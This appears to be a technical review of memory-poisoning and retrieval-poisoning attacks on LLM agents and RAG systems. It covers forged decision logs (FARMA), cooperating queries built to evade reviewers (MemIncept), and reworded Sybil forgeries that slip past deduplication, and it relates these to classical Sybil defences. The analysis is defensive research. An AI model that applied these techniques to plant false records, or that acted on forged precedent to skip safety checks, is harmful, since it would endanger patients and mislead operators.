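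Karamchandani and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of agent. The attacker wanted a health-records agent to insert patient data without validation, a question-answering agent to skip its verification lookups, and a shopping agent to buy a product without comparing alternatives.

They ran each task once with an empty memory and once after planting the forgeries, keeping the task and random seeds the same. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the safe action in the clean run and the attacker's chosen action in the poisoned run. This definition excludes cases in which the agent would have behaved unsafely anyway. Each setup had 50 trials. These are the attack success rates on GPT-4o-mini:

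| Task | No defence | A-MemGuard, heuristic version | A-MemGuard, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | Not tested |
| Shopping | 48% | 38% | Not tested |

On health records, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same results as GPT-4o-mini. With 50 successes in 50 trials, each of these rates has a 95% confidence interval of 92.9% to 100%. A-MemGuard prevented three more attacks out of 50 on one of the other two tasks and five more on the other. Differences this small could easily be chance, so they are little evidence that A-MemGuard helped.

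The group also checked whether agents normally use this kind of memory. In 100 harmless tasks, the health-records agent retrieved past reasoning 98% of the time, and agents used what they retrieved 63.3% of the time. The attack therefore relies on memory that agents often use.

### Why health records were the easiest target

Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to what the agent could see when it made its decision. The health-records agent mainly had to choose between importing data with or without validation, and nothing in its prompt competed with the forged precedent. The question-answering agent could see two retrieved passages and the shopping agent could see three product listings, which gave the model other evidence to use.

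This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in subject, number of possible actions and safety step. The experiment did not add competing evidence to the health-records task or remove it from the other two, so it cannot show which difference mattered.

In a separate implementation, *Proof-of-Execution Memory* also used health-records, question-answering and shopping scenarios. In all three, the agent chose whether to perform or skip a safety step. The plainly worded forgeries succeeded in all 180 trials on each of three models, including the question-answering and shopping trials. This suggests that neither subject protects an agent by itself and that the structure of the decision matters. The trials do not separate the effect of having only two choices from that of having no competing evidence.

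This matters for hospitals because many safety decisions have this simple structure. An agent deciding whether to repeat a check may have little information beyond a memory of earlier checks.

### How much amplification contributes

Karamchandani and colleagues argue that FARMA defeats A-MemGuard because of amplification. They expect A-MemGuard to catch attacks that plant fewer records than FARMA, such as MemoryGraft. But they report no success rate for the three seeds alone and no test of MemoryGraft against A-MemGuard, so their evaluation doesn't show how much the extra entries contributed.

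The number of genuine records also matters. The clean run used an empty memory, but the evaluation does not include a count of genuine records in the store for the poisoned run. If that run also started with an empty memory, the seeds would have been the only records and would have formed a unanimous consensus before amplification began.

Suppose instead that the store held g genuine records, all contradicting the attacker's claim, and that ten cycles added ten forgeries to the three seeds. In a simple majority vote over the whole store, the seeds alone would win if g were less than 3, and all 13 forgeries would win if g were less than 13. The ten added forgeries would therefore change the result only if g were between 3 and 12. If the defence compared four retrieved records, this range might not apply, because three high-ranking seeds would already be a majority.

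The A-MemGuard result also may not reflect how the published defence performs. Karamchandani and colleagues describe the defence as comparing new entries with a clustered history, but the published version compares the reasoning paths of records the agent has retrieved. Their two configurations may behave differently from that version, particularly when only some of the forgeries reach the context.

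*Proof-of-Execution Memory* provides evidence that forged notes can persuade an undefended agent without an amplified precedent. In its experiment, a language model wrote notes meant to convince the agent while avoiding the signals used by SENTINEL, FARMA's companion defence. These signals include claims about numbers of earlier runs, so the notes could not cite a growing count. When the notes were tested individually, 100% succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, 77% on GPT-4o and 62% on Llama-3.1-8B. The search stopped after ten successes, which biases these rates upward, but many notes clearly worked without citing a count.

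The same preprint tested an anomaly detector that compares each note with a separate collection of the agent's ordinary notes. Forgeries never enter this collection, so an attacker cannot make them look normal by adding more of them to memory. Reworded forgeries still succeeded 85% of the time on both GPT models, because the detector measured only overlap in wording and each forgery was worded like an ordinary note. A better detector might catch more of them, but the result shows that a forgery can evade anomaly detection without support from other forgeries.

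Other evidence suggests that the number of forgeries does matter against some defences. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a study of document retrieval, examined RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which are meant to keep answers reliable when some retrieved passages are malicious. Attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time with one forged passage in the context, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. This comparison sorts queries by how many forged passages they happened to retrieve, so the groups may also differ in other ways.

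Amplification probably helps an attack least when the agent has no defence and no relevant history, since one convincing log may be enough. It is more likely to help when genuine records compete for a place in the context or when a defence counts how many records agree. A direct test would vary the number of genuine records and compare the three seeds alone, the seeds with ten paraphrases, and the seeds with ten entries that cite earlier runs. Adding the paraphrases would show the effect of having more records, and any further increase in the attack's success with the citing entries would show the effect of apparent precedent.

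### Limits of the FARMA results

FARMA assumes that the attacker has repeated write access, which is harder to get than the ability to send an email or ask an ordinary question. The success rates therefore do not include the chance of gaining that access.

The tests were also simulations. The health-records task used demonstration data from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised patient records, and the authors note that they did not reproduce long conversations or the variety of memory writes in a deployed system. A working hospital agent would keep adding genuine records, some of which might contradict the forgeries. But if the attack succeeded, the agent might also add genuine logs of unsafe imports, which would support the attacker's account.

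All three models are old by late 2026 standards, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the attack. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, forgeries reworded by hand succeeded 98% of the time on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 44% of the time on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* suggests that more capable models are better at understanding indirect hints that a check is complete. On the MemPoison benchmark, GPT-5 had the highest undefended rate of the ten models tested, at 66.9% across all cases. These experiments do not show that every newer model is vulnerable to forged precedent, but they give no sign that greater capability alone solves the problem.

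### Cooperating queries in MemIncept

FARMA's entries openly refer to one another, which a reviewer could notice. *MemIncept*, a method presented at ICML 2026, instead uses ordinary-looking queries to create records that support one another. The attacker does not need to see the agent's internal workings (a black-box setting) or write to the memory store directly.

A query that openly promotes the attacker's goal may change the agent's behaviour, but it is easy to detect. Making the query look harmless makes it harder to notice but usually reduces its influence. MemIncept is meant to overcome this trade-off by dividing the influence among several queries, so that none has to be convincing by itself.

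It finds these queries through an evolutionary search, which generally means varying candidate solutions, scoring them and keeping the better ones for the next round. A forward pass looks for a set of queries that together lead the agent to the attacker's chosen outcome. A backward pass starts from the victim's likely requests and keeps the attacker's queries close to them in meaning, so that the agent will later retrieve the resulting records. The final set has to satisfy both passes, because the attack works only if the agent retrieves the records and they change its decision.

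In the hospital case, the backward pass would favour queries about importing discharge files, since these resemble what a clerk will ask. The forward pass would favour combinations that make validation seem unnecessary. The search would keep sets that score reasonably well on both.

According to the abstract, MemIncept significantly outperformed single-record attacks across several agents. Its success rates were comparable to those of explicit attacks, while automated filters and human reviewers had difficulty flagging its queries. The abstract gives no figures for these results and does not state whether the single-record attacks placed as many records in the agent's context. This matters because five records could be more effective than one even if they did not support one another.

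In FARMA, much of the support between records is written into their text as citations and counts, whereas in MemIncept it comes from the records' combined effect on the model. A defender could check a trustworthy log of past actions and find that the runs claimed in FARMA's records never happened. MemIncept's records need not claim any such runs, and each stored exchange may describe a query that a user really sent.

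The description of MemIncept leaves unclear whether its records each supply something the others lack or simply encourage the same behavior. The interaction measure from MemPoison could help answer this. If removing any one record made the agent behave safely, the attack would depend on the agent retrieving all of them, and a defender could stop it by catching just one. If the agent still behaved unsafely after several records were removed, some of the records would be redundant, and the defender would have to find most of the set.

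## How a few forged records become a majority of what is retrieved

A defence that looks for agreement among retrieved records has only a few records to compare. The agent retrieves the records closest to the request, and the attacker writes forgeries to be close to it, so the share of forgeries among the retrieved records can be much larger than their share of the whole store.

### Why a large store gives little protection

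Suppose the hospital's agent has 10,000 records, retrieves the four closest to each request, and is asked to import a discharge file. The four closest genuine records have cosine similarities of 0.96, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.91 with the request. An attacker has planted three forged logs about importing discharge files, with similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95. The agent retrieves all three forgeries and only the closest genuine record, so forgeries make up 75% of the retrieved records despite being 0.03% of the store.

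Only the highest-scoring genuine records can prevent a forged majority. For at least r forgeries to enter the top k, the r-th best forgery must score higher than the (k − r + 1)-th best genuine record. With k = 4 and r = 3, the third-best forgery must outscore the second-best genuine record, and here it does, 0.95 to 0.94. Adding a million unrelated records would not change the result, but adding one genuine log that scores 0.96 would push out the third forgery.

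The preprint *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* defines the retrieved poison occupancy m_k(q) as the number of forgeries among the k records retrieved for a request q. Their share is m_k(q)/k. In the example, m_4 is 3, so the share is 0.75. A request is exposed if at least one retrieved record is forged, and it has a retrieved majority if more than half are.

### Three forgeries among 53 candidates

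The preprint measures occupancy in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from documents found by a search system. The main experiment used four runs of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. For each question, a language model chose a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short encyclopedia-style passages, each stating that answer in different words.

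These three passages joined 50 genuine ones that a keyword search had found for the question. An embedding model ranked all 53, and the top five went to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, which wrote the answer.

If the system had picked five of the 53 at random, the probability of picking all three forgeries would have been

(5 × 4 × 3) / (53 × 52 × 51) = 60 / 140,556 ≈ 0.04%

and the probability of picking at least one would have been about 26%. In the experiment, all three forgeries reached the top five for 52.9% of questions, and at least one did so for 94.1%. These two figures imply an average of between 2.0 and 2.4 forgeries in every five passages.

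The forgeries competed with the 50 genuine passages in the collection that best matched the question's keywords. But the experimenters added the forgeries directly to this pool, without requiring them to pass the keyword search. When the experimenters put them in the full search index instead, exposure fell to 76.6%, and the rate at which forgeries made up a majority of the retrieved passages fell to 19.9%. An attacker could probably reverse some of this drop by repeating the question's words in each forged passage.

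The keyword search prevented most of the retrieved majorities but a much smaller share of the wrong answers. An attack counts as successful if the model's response contains the attacker's wrong answer. The preprint's main success rate, which covers only exposed questions, was 57.6% on an undefended model when the forgeries skipped the keyword search and 51.3% when they had to pass it. Over all targeted questions, success fell from 54.7% to roughly 40%.

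### The first forgery does most of the damage

A controlled version of the experiment helps to explain this. It kept each question and its genuine evidence fixed and varied only the number of forgeries in the context, using 510 to 530 questions in each of four runs. The table gives the results for the undefended model, next to the earlier rates for two voting defences, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG:

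| Forgeries among five passages | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, voting defences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | Not reported |
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% |

The first forged passage raised attack success by 42 percentage points, the second by about 6 and the third by less than 4. Forged passages therefore don't need to be in the majority to mislead an undefended model. One reason may be that the genuine evidence was often poor. Without any attack, the model answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly, so a forged passage that answered the question directly may often have been the clearest one available.

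Occupancy matters more when a defence counts votes. These defences seem to cut attack success by about half when there is one forgery, but to make almost no difference when there are two or three. The two columns can be compared only roughly, because the voting column does not come from the controlled version.

### How RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG combine evidence

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024; presented at SaTML 2026) proposed RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages, so a forged passage cannot influence the answers from the others. The system then combines the answers.

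One version extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough of the answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords alone. Under the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) of the n answers. If ten passages all produce an answer, the threshold is 2, so a keyword that comes from only one forgery is dropped, but two forgeries that name the same wrong answer can get it through. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A forged passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

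The guarantee is easiest to see with a plain majority vote. Suppose the attacker controls k′ of the k retrieved passages and cannot change the votes of the other k − k′, which are genuine. If the leading answer among the genuine passages is ahead of the next by more than k′ votes, the forgeries cannot overturn it. With three forgeries among ten passages, a genuine vote of 6 to 1 is safe because the lead is 5, but a vote of 4 to 2 to 1 is not, because the lead is only 2. With three forgeries among five passages, only two genuine votes remain, so the guarantee can never apply.

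Xiang and colleagues consider the problem solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, and their main tests used one malicious passage in ten. In one setup with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer to 38% whatever that one passage contained. The guaranteed share fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. They also note that the defence does not reduce the number of forgeries the search retrieves.

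*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) again has the model answer from each document separately, but a second model, trained to detect contradictions, then compares every pair of answers. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model writes its final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.

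If the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the chosen set contains exactly the genuine documents. With an imperfect detector, the main theorem requires that at most one fifth of the documents are malicious. It also limits the detector's error rates. For example, the rate of false contradictions between genuine documents must stay below μ/m, where m is the number of genuine documents and μ is less than one half. With eight genuine documents, the limit is below 6.25%. Even under these conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks as the number of documents grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues chose is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those scores measure something slightly different, but they suggest that the theorem's conditions may not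 always hold in practice.

### What happens when the forgeries are the largest group

Suppose the hospital's agent retrieves five records, two genuine logs that include validation and three forged logs that omit it. Each forgery contradicts each genuine log, but the logs within each group agree. The three forgeries are therefore the largest consistent set, so ReliabilityRAG would discard both genuine logs. A majority vote would give the same result. Neither method's guarantee covers this case.

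When genuine records disagree, as in the earlier example of eight records, two forgeries out of five can be enough. Suppose two genuine logs support validation, a third recommends sending the file to a supervisor, and two forgeries support skipping the check. The largest sets have two records each. ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie by rank, so it selects the forgeries if one of them ranks first.

In most agent memories, a high rank means only that a record resembles the request, and the attacker writes forged records to have that resemblance. Rank is therefore a less reliable way to break a tie there than in web search, where companies have spent decades making their rankings hard to manipulate.

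This difference also affects how to read Shen and colleagues' results. They report decent accuracy with up to 20 of 50 documents malicious, using a version that samples documents at random and gives higher-ranked ones more weight. But the malicious documents were at the bottom of the ranking. Under the default weights, the last 20 documents carry only about 3.7% of the total weight, while the first 20 carry about 88%. The result applies to an attacker who can reach only the lower ranks and is little evidence about forgeries that reach the top.

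Retrieving more records helps if the attacker cannot plant more forgeries. In a single run with 20 passages instead of five, *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* found that attacks succeeded 20.5% of the time against RobustRAG and 51.7% of the time against an undefended model. Three forgeries could make up at most 15% of those passages. This fits the earlier finding that A-MemGuard improved when the agent retrieved more records. But an attacker who can add forgeries freely needs only 11 to make up a majority of 20 passages.

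The evidence against RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG is incomplete because the preprint reduced both to a vote over short answers. This made their outputs identical and left RobustRAG's keyword counting and ReliabilityRAG's contradiction detector untested. The models were small, at 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the newest, Qwen3.5-9B, attacks on exposed questions succeeded 52.8% of the time without a defence and 47.7% with the vote, so the pattern isn't specific to one old model. In the main experiment, the vote also lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6% when there was no attack.

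### Reworded copies and the filters meant to catch them

An obvious response to a group of matching forgeries is to delete duplicates before counting the records. In the July 2026 preprint *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim tested how well this works when the attacker rewords each passage. "Sybil" refers to one party posing as many, and "polymorphic" means the passages differ in form. They used groups of six passages that support the same wrong answer.

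They measured overlap in wording with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two passages share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two passages each have 100 distinct words and share 50 of them, their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The reworded passages averaged 0.32. A filter that flagged groups with an overlap of 0.60 or more caught every group of near-copies and none of the reworded groups.

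Comparing embeddings works much better, at a cost:

| Cosine threshold | Near-copy groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Genuine same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting looks good, and it shows that rewording does not always defeat deduplication. However, ten retrieved records form 45 pairs. If all ten were genuine records on one topic and errors were independent, a filter that flagged 1.8% of pairs would flag at least one pair about 56% of the time. Lee and Kim also didn't write their passages to evade the embedding filter, so an adaptive attacker might evade it more often.

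They then tested whether rewording changes the model's answer once the forgeries are in the context. In this test, the ten passages always consisted of six forgeries, two passages that supported the correct answer and two fillers. Over 500 questions with Qwen2.5-72B, the results were as follows:

| Outcome | Six near-copies | Six reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
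| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Rewording the forgeries made the attacker's answer nearly six times as common, although they held the same six places in both conditions. The model may treat differently worded passages as separate confirmation, or six different passages may simply be more likely to include a convincing one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

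The near-copies still reduced the model's correct answers, by slightly more than the reworded passages did, so an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from answering correctly gains nothing from rewording. For the hospital, though, an agent that gives no answer and asks a clerk is much safer than one that skips validation.

A retrieved majority doesn't guarantee that the attacker gets the intended answer. The attacker's answer appeared in only 22.8% of cases even though the forgeries filled six of ten places. That is well below the 57.8% for three forgeries in five places in the other experiment, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Lee and Kim used a larger model, showed it an example of declining to answer and counted only exact matches with the attacker's answer. In their main data, with the same fixed mix of passages, the rate ranged from 16.1% to 22.2% across five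 models.

Six forgeries did not always produce a majority when the system ranked the passages itself. From a pool of 1,000 candidates, one retrieval system placed an average of four of the six in the top ten. That still raised their share from 0.6% of the pool to 40% of the context.

### What deduplication does and does not stop

Deduplication stops an attacker from filling the context with copies of one text. Torres and colleagues point out that an earlier attack, which depended on an agent storing the same payload hundreds of times, would fail against even simple deduplication. Removing copies also makes room for genuine records.

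Deduplication still leaves one copy of a forged record, and one forgery was enough to raise attack success to 48.4% on an undefended model. It is therefore more useful together with a vote, which can reject a lone forgery. Deduplication may do little against reworded forgeries. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* separately tested removing passages with similar embeddings and using a ranking method that favours variety. Both left attack success above 54%, compared with 57.6% without a defence.

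In agent memory, deduplication could help the attacker. The hospital agent's genuine logs probably follow a template and differ only in the date and file name, so a word-overlap filter might reduce 20 of them to one. Three forgeries with different wording would all pass the filter. An agent that retrieved four records about imports would then get three forgeries and one genuine log, whereas before the filter it might have retrieved mostly genuine ones. A system could partly prevent this by recording how many genuine runs the remaining log represents, but only if it could verify that those runs happened.

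### How agent memory could change the figures

The RAG experiments used factual questions and fixed collections of passages, and none involved an agent that writes its own memory or acts on what it retrieves. Forged records can also be concentrated in what an agent retrieves from memory. In the MAFIA test described earlier, they made up about 1.5% of the store but, for one pair of patients, an average of 2.63 of the four retrieved records. The rates of exposure and attack success could still be quite different for agents than in the RAG experiments.

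One reason is that the attacker in both preprints knew the exact question the user would later ask and wrote the forgeries for it. An attacker targeting the hospital's agent would have to guess the wording of a future request, which is not hard if clerks ask for the same kind of import every week. But that repetition also helps the defender, because it fills the store with genuine logs that score almost as high as a forgery can.

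Many agents also summarise or extract facts before saving anything, which can remove the false claim or the wording that makes it rank highly. Of the five memory systems that Torres and colleagues tested, only Mem0 and ExpeL, which both rewrite content this way, did not store every payload. They also tended to retrieve the payload less often, with rates as low as 57% on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. These tests used one payload per scenario, so they do not show how rewriting affects a group of forgeries. A summary might also put the forgeries into the same style as the genuine records, making them harder to tell apart.

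Merging can combine several forgeries into one record, which lowers m_k. That would weaken an attack that relies on outnumbering genuine records, but the false claim might survive, as it did in the earlier test of Mem0 in shared memory. Merging could also combine the genuine logs, leaving fewer of them to offset the forgeries.

Write-back, in which the agent stores a record of each task it completes, could make the problem worse over time. Suppose the agent retrieves one forgery and three genuine logs, follows the forgery, skips validation and stores a log of the import. On the next similar request, it might retrieve the forgery, the new log and two of the older logs, so half of the retrieved records now support skipping validation. The occupancy m_4 is still 1, because the new log is the agent's own record of an import that really happened. For an agent with write-back, a defender would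 therefore also need to count the records that trace back to a forgery. Whether their share grows depends on how often the agent follows the forged advice, since every import with validation adds a genuine log that supports validating.

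## Agreement without independence and the Sybil attack

Five records in the hospital agent's memory state that the partner clinic validates its own files. Five clerks may each have checked this with the clinic, or the agent may have saved one email five times. The records could read the same in both cases, but five separate checks are much better evidence than one email.

### When agreement is evidence

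Bayes' rule shows how large the difference is. Suppose that before seeing any of the records, the hospital thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true, which means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report like this is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4, so five of them give

(1/9) × 4⁵ = 1024/9 ≈ 114

which is a probability of about 99%. If four of the reports are copies of the first, they add nothing, because they would exist whether the first was right or wrong. The odds are then (1/9) × 4 = 4/9, a probability of about 31%.

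Reports can also depend on each other without any copying. If all five clerks phoned the same receptionist and she was wrong, they would all repeat her mistake. Sources are independent only if their errors have no common origin.

In practice, a system rarely knows for certain which reports are copies. Suppose that a source makes the report 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and that each later report has a probability c of being a copy of the first. Each later report that agrees then multiplies the odds by

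(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

| Chance that each later report is a copy | Probability of the claim after five matching reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 100% | 31% |

Even 31% is too high if the records are forged. An attacker who wants the agent to skip validation would plant the claim whether or not it was true, so even the first forged record is no evidence for it. The probability should stay at 10% however many records the attacker forges.

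### Looking for copied mistakes

Researchers who combine data from many websites faced this problem long before language agents existed. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines as false stories that spread across sources.

In the same year, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, proposed a way to detect copying from the answers alone. A question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so two good sources will often share true answers but will rarely make the same mistake unless one copied the other or both copied a third.

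Let ε be the share of answers a source gets wrong, n the number of possible false answers to a question, and c the probability that a copier copies a particular answer. Each question that both sources answer multiplies the odds of copying by one of these factors:

- same true answer: 1 − c + c/(1 − ε)
- same false answer: 1 − c + cn/ε
- different answers: 1 − c

With the values used in the main experiment (ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8), the factors are 1.2, about 400 and 0.2, so one shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than 30 shared true answers.

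The method uses the true answers to identify copiers, but it also has to identify copiers to work out which answers are true, so the algorithm starts with a guess and updates both in turn until the results settle. It then reduces each vote according to the probability that the source copied it. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of dependence, with c = 0.8, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or about 2.1 in total.

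The method was more accurate than a plain majority vote on real lists of book authors from 877 online bookstores. The majority vote was right for 71% of the 100 books checked against their covers. Discounting copied information raised this to 83%, and also accounting for each store's accuracy and the similarity between lists raised it to 89%.

A simulated attack gave more mixed results. The attackers tried to impose a false answer on 25 ordinary sources, only five of which were independent. When the attackers copied all their other answers from a single source, even 1,000 failed. When they copied only half of those answers and picked the rest at random, they looked independent and six were enough. Four were enough if they copied 80% of their other answers from a source that was always right on those questions. With this last strategy, changing five answers took more than 700 attackers. But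 at most 100 attackers were needed to change 50 answers when they copied only half of their other answers, so the method did not reliably make larger attacks require many attackers.

An attacker who plants records in agent memory might need only one false answer, and can surround it with true or varied material. The method also needs many answers from each source to compare, but a single record often contains only one claim. A memory system would therefore have to compare writers or websites with long histories instead of individual records.

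Sources can also agree because they are both right. Under the settings above, two sources that agree on 50 true answers and never disagree would look like copiers, because 1.2⁵⁰ is about 9,100. Estimating a separate error rate for each source reduces this problem, since two very accurate sources should agree almost all the time, but it requires enough data about each source.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* reimplemented the copy-detection method as a rule for admitting claims to memory. Depending on the model family, the rule admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones. It rejected every verbatim copy of a false claim, but when the copy was reworded, a model answering from the memory repeated the false claim in 65% of test configurations.

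These results provide little evidence about the original statistical idea. The reimplementation grouped copies by text similarity, and on three of the four model families it made exactly the same decisions as a simpler rule that requires two dissimilar sources. Such a rule will reject many true claims that only one source supports.

### Consensus cues in persistent agents

Apparent agreement can sway language models even when no rule tells them to count votes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, one of the two agents in MPBench, in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. OpenClaw has a feature called heartbeat, which regularly checks email, news feeds and other sources without a request from the user. In the version they tested, whatever OpenClaw read during these checks entered the same session as the user's conversation,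 so a post that the user never saw could affect a later answer.

The team built an isolated copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts about software, financial services and academic papers. One post recommended a version of a login library with a known security flaw. Each post came from either a moderator or an ordinary user, and its comments either all endorsed it or included at least one expressing doubt. The team then asked the agent a related question in the same session and counted the attack as successful if it acted on the false information.

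When a moderator wrote the post and every comment endorsed it, the attack's success rate ranged from 16.7% against agents with a sceptical persona to 61.1% against agents with a bold one. Web search barely helped the agents, with success rates still ranging from 11.1% to 61.1%. Removing the consensus sharply reduced the effect even when a moderator had written the post, but replacing the moderator with an ordinary user left much of it in place. Zhang and colleagues point out that this suits attackers, who may not be able to become moderators but can often open several accounts.

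However, the experiment compared unanimous support with comments that included a doubt. The agent may therefore have responded to the information in the doubt rather than to the loss of consensus. Including a post with no comments would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The effect could also last beyond the session. When the user asked the agent to review the session and save useful findings, the agent saved the false content in 91.1% of runs and acted on it in a new session in 75.6%. When the false post was one of 20, these rates fell to 28.9% and 17.8%. When the user didn't ask it to save anything, the agent saved none of the false content. All these runs used posts with both a moderator and unanimous comments, so they don't show whether consensus makes an agent more likely to store a claim. The preprint tested only Claude Haiku 4.5, which also judged the answers, on an OpenClaw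 version from January 2026.

### Douceur's model of false identities

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many in a system that counts identities, for example by opening several accounts to fake a consensus. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced the name in a study of peer-to-peer systems, in which computers cooperate without a central server. Such a system might store a file on five computers so that no single bad one can destroy it. If one attacker runs all five under different names, the extra copies provide no protection against that attacker.

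Douceur distinguishes an entity, which is a real participant, from an identity, which is the name others know it by, such as a cryptographic key. Correct entities present one identity each, while faulty ones may present many. All entities communicate only through a shared network, where every message arrives within a limited time. Real networks are less reliable, so if participants can't tell whether identities belong to different entities in this model, they will hardly do better in practice.

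Without a trusted authority, a participant can either test an identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted. A direct test has to demand something that one entity could not do for two identities at once. Douceur considers tests of communication, storage and computation. In the computation test, the tester sends a random value y, and the other party has to find values x and z for which

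hash(x | y | z) ends in n zero bits

Here the vertical bars join the values together. Finding a solution takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts, while checking it takes one. The tester can therefore make each identity require a lot of computation while doing almost none itself.

Two results limit such tests. First, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit can pass the test for at least ρ identities (rounded down). A test that an old laptop can pass will therefore admit many identities from a data centre. Second, the tester must test all identities at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass the test for any number of identities, one after another. Storage is a partial exception, since the tester can keep checking that the data is still there, but honest participants then have to give up most of their storage for as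 long as the checks continue.

### Identities that vouch for one another

Testing everyone directly takes a lot of resources, so a system might also accept any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. Douceur shows that this makes matters worse. A group of n attackers can create an unlimited number of identities if n is at least q, or if the group's total resources at least equal those of q + n minimal participants. With q = 3, three attackers are enough, and so is one attacker with the resources of four minimal participants. The attackers pass the test three times, and those three identities then vouch for all the others.

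If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q participants. With 100 honest participants and q = 5, the attacker can obtain 20 identities.

FARMA, which plants forged decision logs, has a similar structure. Its three seeds correspond to the first accepted identities, and the later logs cite earlier runs as support. If a memory system accepted any record supported by three stored ones, the three seeds would be enough to admit any number of further forgeries. If it required ten supporting records, the attacker would only need to plant ten seeds.

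In one respect, the attacker has an easier task in agent memory than in Douceur's model. A plugin with write permission can store its seeds with almost no effort, whereas each of the first identities in Douceur's model has to pass a resource-intensive test. The two attacks also use different kinds of support, since a voucher supports the claim that an identity belongs to a separate participant, while a citation supports the claim that a practice is safe. Most agents have no formal rule for accepting citations, so FARMA depends on the model treating them as credible.

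Douceur concludes that without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. All participants would need nearly equal resources, and they would have to test every identity at the same time. If they accepted identities that others vouched for, they would have to require more vouchers than there are faulty participants in the whole system.

The authority can also be a body that issues no certificates, such as the one that allocates internet addresses. Some systems relied on that body without saying so, because they identified computers partly by their addresses. Douceur warns that a change made to such a mechanism for unrelated reasons can remove the protection, and gives the example of a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses.

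### What the classical defences cost

The most direct defense is for an authority to check each participant and issue them a certificate for a single identity, as a company does when it gives every employee an account. Someone has to run the checks, participants lose some privacy, and everyone depends on the authority being honest and competent. A certificate also doesn't stop its holder from lying, and a thief can use a stolen one.

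Proof of work, the method behind Bitcoin, lets people create as many identities as they like but gives them influence in proportion to the computing power they spend, so splitting that power among a thousand identities gains nothing. Participants must keep competing, so an attacker can't use the same computation for one identity after another. Proof of stake instead gives influence in proportion to the money that participants lock up and can lose. Proof of work costs electricity and proof of stake ties up capital, so the richest participants have the most influence in both. A fee for each memory record would have the same weakness, because an attacker who expects to redirect a large invoice could easily afford it.

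Another approach, SybilGuard (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006), uses trusted links between people. It assumes that an attacker can create any number of false accounts but can persuade only a few honest people to link to them. Each participant sends out a kind of random walk along these links and accepts another participant if their paths cross. Paths from honest people rarely reach the false accounts because so few links lead there.

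In a network of n honest participants, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √n log n false identities for each link between the attacker and an honest person. Its successor, SybilLimit (2008), reduced this to the order of log n. Both need a network of genuine trust relationships whose honest part is well connected. A small honest community with few outside links could look much like a group of false accounts. Agent memory has no obvious equivalent to these trust relationships, because an attacker can add citations between records without winning anyone's trust.

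FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, comes closest to addressing the problem of records that agree too well. It protects federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. An attacker who controls many clients will push them towards the same goal, so their updates tend to point in a similar direction. Honest clients' updates usually vary more because their data differ. FoolsGold compares the clients' update histories by cosine similarity and gives less weight to clients whose histories are too similar.

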